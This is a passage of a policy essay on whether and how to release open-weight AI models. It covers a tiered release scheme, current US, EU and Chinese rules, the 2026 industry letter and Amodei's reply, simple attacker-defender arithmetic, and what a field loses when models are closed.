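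Releasing a weaker version is the most common of these measures. OpenAI published gpt-oss two days before it launched the stronger GPT-5 as a closed product. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, describes an unspoken consensus among AI companies: "open source behind the frontier, closed source at the cutting edge". The weaker model is enough for a small firm that wants to sort invoices on its own computers, but not for a researcher who studies how the strongest models fail. The gap between the open and closed models can become permanent if the developer always has a newer product to protect.

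### The tiered scheme in *Beyond the Binary*

*Beyond the Binary*, by three researchers at a Brussels think tank called the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a scheme that combines several of these measures.

1. Government AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as chemistry and biosecurity describe specific threats. The institutes set a risk threshold for each threat and publish their test methods.
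2. Before release, the developer tests the model and assembles a safety case, which is a structured argument that the evidence shows the model to be safe enough.
3. If the model stays below the thresholds, the developer releases the weights openly. The think tank expects this to remain appropriate for most models.
4. If the model exceeds a threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials may download it. The think tank compares this with UK Biobank, which vets scientists before they can use its medical data.
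5. Other researchers can experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled computing environment that never hands over the weights.
6. If no tier is safe, the developer does not release the model at all.

A model can also move to a more open tier if better protections appear. Researchers are working on training that makes safeguards harder to remove, on encrypting weights so that only people with a key can modify them, and on erasing dangerous knowledge after training. The think tank describes all three as early-stage. It also wants governments to prepare for misuse, for example by tracking AI-written attack code and tightening controls on laboratory equipment.

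The scheme's main advantage is that it gives reviewers an option between releasing a worrying model and withholding it. The biologists who reviewed the H5N1 papers had no such option ready, so they had to choose between publishing and suppressing them. A sandbox also makes leaks less likely, since no copy leaves the building. But somebody has to keep paying for the computers and the staff who vet applications, and the think tank expects developers who believe in openness to do so.

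The first step is the hardest, because the scheme sets no numerical thresholds. Experts may also disagree about where the danger lies. The think tank describes two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from RAND. Both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat without a lot of human expertise. The National Academies focused on specialised design tools and were fairly reassuring, while RAND tested general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level. An institute that relied on only one report could easily set its thresholds for the wrong kind of model.

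### Who is best placed to decide?

Developers know their own work best and can act before anyone else has seen it. But they earn the revenue and bear little of the harm, and each one sets its own standard. In May 2025, Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4, and DeepSeek openly released an update of R1. By July, the updated R1 outscored Opus 4 on a combined index of general benchmarks, according to *Beyond the Binary*. General benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may well have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but nobody was required to check before the release.

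A professional community can ask more of its members than the law requires, and it can act quickly, as biologists did in 1974. But it has little influence over people who don't need its approval. The drone developers' rule against weapons applied only to their own team.

Funders can refuse money and publishers can refuse to publish, and a funder can act before a dangerous result exists. That works well for university biologists and would probably work for university roboticists. But AI companies pay for their own research and publish it on their own websites. Sites that host models are their nearest equivalent to a publisher, and developers can avoid those too. NTIA gives the example of Mistral, which distributed its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host to receive a takedown request. The agency adds that very large models are easier to control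 because people usually run them in commercial data centres. The companies that rent out computers may therefore be more useful gatekeepers than journals, though only for models too big to run in an office.

Governments can bind every developer in their territory and consider harm to people who are not customers, but they can also be clumsy. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to export its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it abruptly disabled both models for all customers worldwide. The letter had this effect only because the models were closed. If Anthropic had already published the weights,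 people who had downloaded them could have kept using them.

It would make sense for developers to go on deciding about most models, and for an outside evaluator with early access, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, to check developers' tests of the strongest ones. A government would need to step in only if the evaluator found a serious danger and the developer still wanted to release the model. This arrangement relies heavily on the evaluator, which would have to be independent of both the developer and the government.

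### What current rules ask of open releases

The United States, the European Union and China all treat open-weight models differently from closed ones, though for different reasons.

| Rules | What they cover | How they treat open releases |
|---|---|---|
| US testing framework, August 2026 | The closed American models most capable of hacking, by voluntary agreement | Exempts them, at least at first |
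| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose systemic risk | Removes some paperwork, but none of the extra duties |
| China's draft export controls, October 2026 | Restricted technology that moves from China to other countries | Leaves out what is already public and promises automatic licences for new releases |

In July 2024, after reading 332 public comments, NTIA concluded that the evidence was not good enough to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restricting them later. It told the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds set beforehand, and then act if necessary, perhaps by restricting access. This is close to a review with a higher bar for changing the default. NTIA acknowledged that, under this approach, evidence of danger might appear only after developers had built or released the dangerous models. Its definition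 left out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the 1.4-billion-parameter protein model that EvolutionaryScale released would have fallen outside it even if it could design toxins well.

President Trump revoked the order behind that report in January 2025. His June 2026 order sets up a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Under the Federal Register text, the relevant section does not authorise compulsory licensing.

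In August officials showed companies the framework for carrying this out. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models. Citing American reports, the Chinese state news agency adds in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (新华网, 2026) ("White House AI review excludes American open-weight models") that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jump. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

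The exemption is hard to defend as a safety measure. The government asks developers of closed models to test first, even though they are the ones who can correct a mistake after release. In August, open-weight models were less capable than the best American ones. Officials could cite that gap, but it is a reason to exempt weaker models of both kinds, and it would not cover an open-weight model that caught up.

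The EU's AI Act handles this better. A developer that publishes a model's weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documents that other developers must provide to regulators and companies building on their models. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A model doesn't qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or the developer charges for it. Above all, the exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if the compute used to train it exceeds a set threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open. Since nobody can monitor downloaded copies, the EU's code of practice steers open developers towards safeguards and clear documentation before release, according to *Beyond the Binary*.

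AI Frontiers objects that a developer whose model crosses a threshold of this kind suddenly faces duties and possible liability that suit companies with control over their users. This is a fair objection to monitoring requirements, which open developers can't meet, but a weaker one to testing before release, which they can do as well as anyone.

China's draft is the most detailed of the three. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would control a large language model that exceeds $10^{26}$ training operations, exceeds 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable models. 荣 (2026) gives these limits in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No escape: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world") and applies them to existing models. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed the parameter limit, but their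 open versions fall outside the controls because they are already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the limit, but it is closed and therefore not exempt.

A new open release would need a licence, but China's commerce ministry has promised to grant it automatically, so a developer could more or less report the release and go ahead. A Chinese company that installed a restricted model on one foreign customer's servers would therefore face closer scrutiny than one that posted the same model for everybody. Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through an API or an app.

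This is backwards as a precaution against misuse, but it makes more sense as a way to keep ownership of valuable technology in China. 荣 connects the draft with Manus, an AI start-up that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta before Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. Publishing a model does not transfer its ownership to a foreign company. The draft does address misuse in places, such as its ban on exporting technology for generating malicious code. Officials would also learn from the licences what was coming, and a later government could grant them less automatically. AsiaOne notes that in July Chinese authorities discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

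### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, reports circulated that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and many other companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter defending open weights. They argued that open weights let universities and small firms build on advanced AI cheaply, keep prices down, and save customers from depending on one supplier. They conceded that published weights "are beyond the original developer's control", but pointed out that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

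Anthropic did not sign. In a statement the company published, Dario Amodei replied that it had never called for a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He thought that compulsory tests of capable models, open and closed, would have to be global to work. He wrote that whether open models add risk should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

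The two sides disagree less than the publicity suggested. Neither wants a ban, and the signatories also favour rigorous evaluation. But neither specifies what an open-weight model must do to pass, and much depends on that. If evaluators test models with their safeguards on, open-weight models will pass too easily, because attackers can remove the safeguards. If evaluators remove the safeguards from open models only, a capable open model will fail where an equally capable closed one passes. The second test measures the real risk more accurately, but it amounts to a ban on open weights for models above a certain level of ability. Amodei hopes that new training methods will make open models safer. Until they do, supporters of compulsory testing should admit that it would prevent some models from being released openly.

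Critics suspect the motives behind such tests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and others think more scrutiny of open models could lead to regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. Anthropic was willing to accept burdens itself, since it had supported a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies. But a rich company can bear a burden that would put a small one out of business. Exempting less capable models, as Amodei proposes, removes much of the problem for start-ups but not for a small laboratory with a very good model.

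The defenders of open weights have interests too. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) observes that Nvidia gains when many companies train models and none is strong enough to design its own chips, and that Hugging Face earns its money from a platform for sharing models. He includes himself, since academic research like his depends on open models. (He wrote as a Cornell professor but also works for Google DeepMind.) If nearly everyone who argues about a rule stands to gain from it, their motives are a poor guide to whether the rule is right. More useful questions are who pays the evaluators, whether the pass marks are public, and whether they apply equally to everyone. The unpublished American framework does badly on the last two.

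AI Frontiers puts the burden of proof on restriction. It would allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only if confident evidence showed an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures could not reduce. *Beyond the Binary* would open a model only if credible evidence showed that its risks were under control. The two rules agree when a model is clearly harmless or clearly dangerous, but when the evidence is unclear, as it increasingly is, the first would allow release and the second would not.

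The AI Frontiers essay supports its rule with the claim that "even the best models currently offer bad actors only negligible advantages". That was defensible in August 2025, but a year later open-weight models could break into weakly defended company networks by themselves. Although the essay criticizes precaution, it accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluation and a written release decision.

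### Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?

The companies that signed the July letter argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. This is persuasive if attackers will get the ability anyway, but circular if they get it from the release. Defenders can also use closed models, although some can't send private code to another company, and a closed model may refuse to help others with anything that looks like hacking.

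For software, a rough calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose attackers find a share $a$ of the flaws in a system, defenders find a share $d$, and defenders manage to fix a share $r$ of what they find before anyone exploits it. If the two groups search independently, the share of flaws that attackers can use is

$$a(1 - rd).$$

In the invented example below, a release doubles what attackers find but helps defenders even more.

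| | Attackers find | Defenders find | Usable flaws if defenders fix everything they find | Usable flaws if they fix half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 10% | 30% | 7% | 8.5% |
| After the release | 20% | 80% | 4% | 12% |

The same release can make people safer or less safe, depending on whether defenders fix more than about 77% of the flaws they find. A web browser that updates itself might reach that level, but hospital equipment that a technician has to update by hand probably won't. Attackers and defenders who use the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which favours whoever searches first. This is the best argument for giving defenders a head start.

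Biology is the extreme case, because $r$ may be close to zero. Even Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that produced COVID-19 vaccines unusually fast, left people unprotected for many months. Amodei, who gives this example, goes too far if he means that attackers generally gain more, and the letter's signatories go too far in the other direction. A field can make a reasonable guess about its own case by asking how quickly the people at risk can repair the weaknesses the technology exposes. Defenders who want open models could strengthen their case by making these repairs faster.

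### Does one developer's restraint matter?

Many in the debate doubt that one country or company achieves anything by holding back its work. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that if the United States gave up on open weights, Chinese models would spread through the rest of the world anyway. He wants the American government to promise developers tens of billions of dollars for open-weight models that meet safety and performance standards. He also suggests that the United States share methods for making open models safer, much as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

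This argument is right about a developer whose model is no better than what people can already download, since withholding it protects nobody. But it does not cover a developer that is ahead. If the company that leads in hacking ability published its weights today, attackers might have that ability four to seven months earlier than they otherwise would. Withholding the weights is the only way for the company to gain those months, which would help if defenders used them. Restraint therefore matters most for the leader and least for the followers, who tend to be the ones releasing their models.

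Publishing safer American models would also do less against attackers than Hedlin hopes, because attackers will pick the most useful model available, and adding a safer one does not remove the others. Honest users would still benefit. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) reports that independent tests found Chinese open-weight models much easier to hijack than American ones, which matters to a company whose software depends on them. Hedlin's proposal to share safety methods is more promising, because it could change the models that attackers would otherwise choose.

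When several developers are equally advanced, the effect of one holding back depends on what the others do. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each of the other four has a 50% chance of releasing its own. If one company holds back, the chance that nobody releases such a model is $0.5^4$, or about 6%. If an agreement cut the others' chance of releasing to 10% each, the chance that nobody releases one would rise to $0.9^4$, or about 66%. The company makes the same sacrifice either way, but the agreement makes it about ten times as likely to prevent a release.

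This is why Amodei wants China included in any testing scheme. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too. There are a few signs of such cooperation. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and China's commerce ministry has spoken of working with other countries on the spread of dangerous AI. Hedlin adds that an agreement would be easier to reach if both countries had strong open-weight models to restrict, since otherwise China might see American proposals as a way to slow a competitor. None of this amounts to an agreement yet, and without one, a developer has good reason to hold back if it is ahead of its rivals, but perhaps not if it is level with them.

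### What a field loses by closing too early

Losing open models would hurt researchers first. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research". According to AI Frontiers, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama by August 2025. Many are surely trivial, but no company could have planned or approved the useful ones in advance.

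Prices would probably rise as well. The Manhattan Institute explains that anyone with servers can offer an open-weight model to customers, so competition pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, calls for more American open models on the grounds that they lower costs and give people local control. Nobody has measured these benefits well. *Beyond the Binary* found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy and had to infer their contribution from research on open-source software and open science.

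AI Frontiers is most concerned about the loss of independence. If a handful of companies own the only capable models, everyone else has to rent them on terms that can change without notice. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers discovered that a government letter could cut off their models overnight. A hospital running its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it.

These losses complicate the argument from irreversibility, because closing can have lasting effects too. Students who cannot study strong models will choose other subjects, small companies will fail, and firms that gain power over an important technology may use that power to keep the rules that protect them. A six-month closure does little of this damage, but a ten-year closure may do as much lasting harm as a bad release, although the harm would be gradual rather than a sudden loss of life.

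Somebody also has to pay for openness. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but Artzi says that training a model takes hardware and energy that no volunteer can donate. The Manhattan Institute's answer is for the leading American companies to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have checked the risks, in return for protection from antitrust law. The companies want Congress to grant this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats and against rivals who train models on their outputs.

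The trade would make the companies that gain most from closed models release open ones, and researchers could plan around the releases. It could fail if the companies decided they could do without the protection or offered models too weak to be worth having. Evaluators might also come under pressure to pass a model because its release date had arrived, so Congress would have to let them delay the release.
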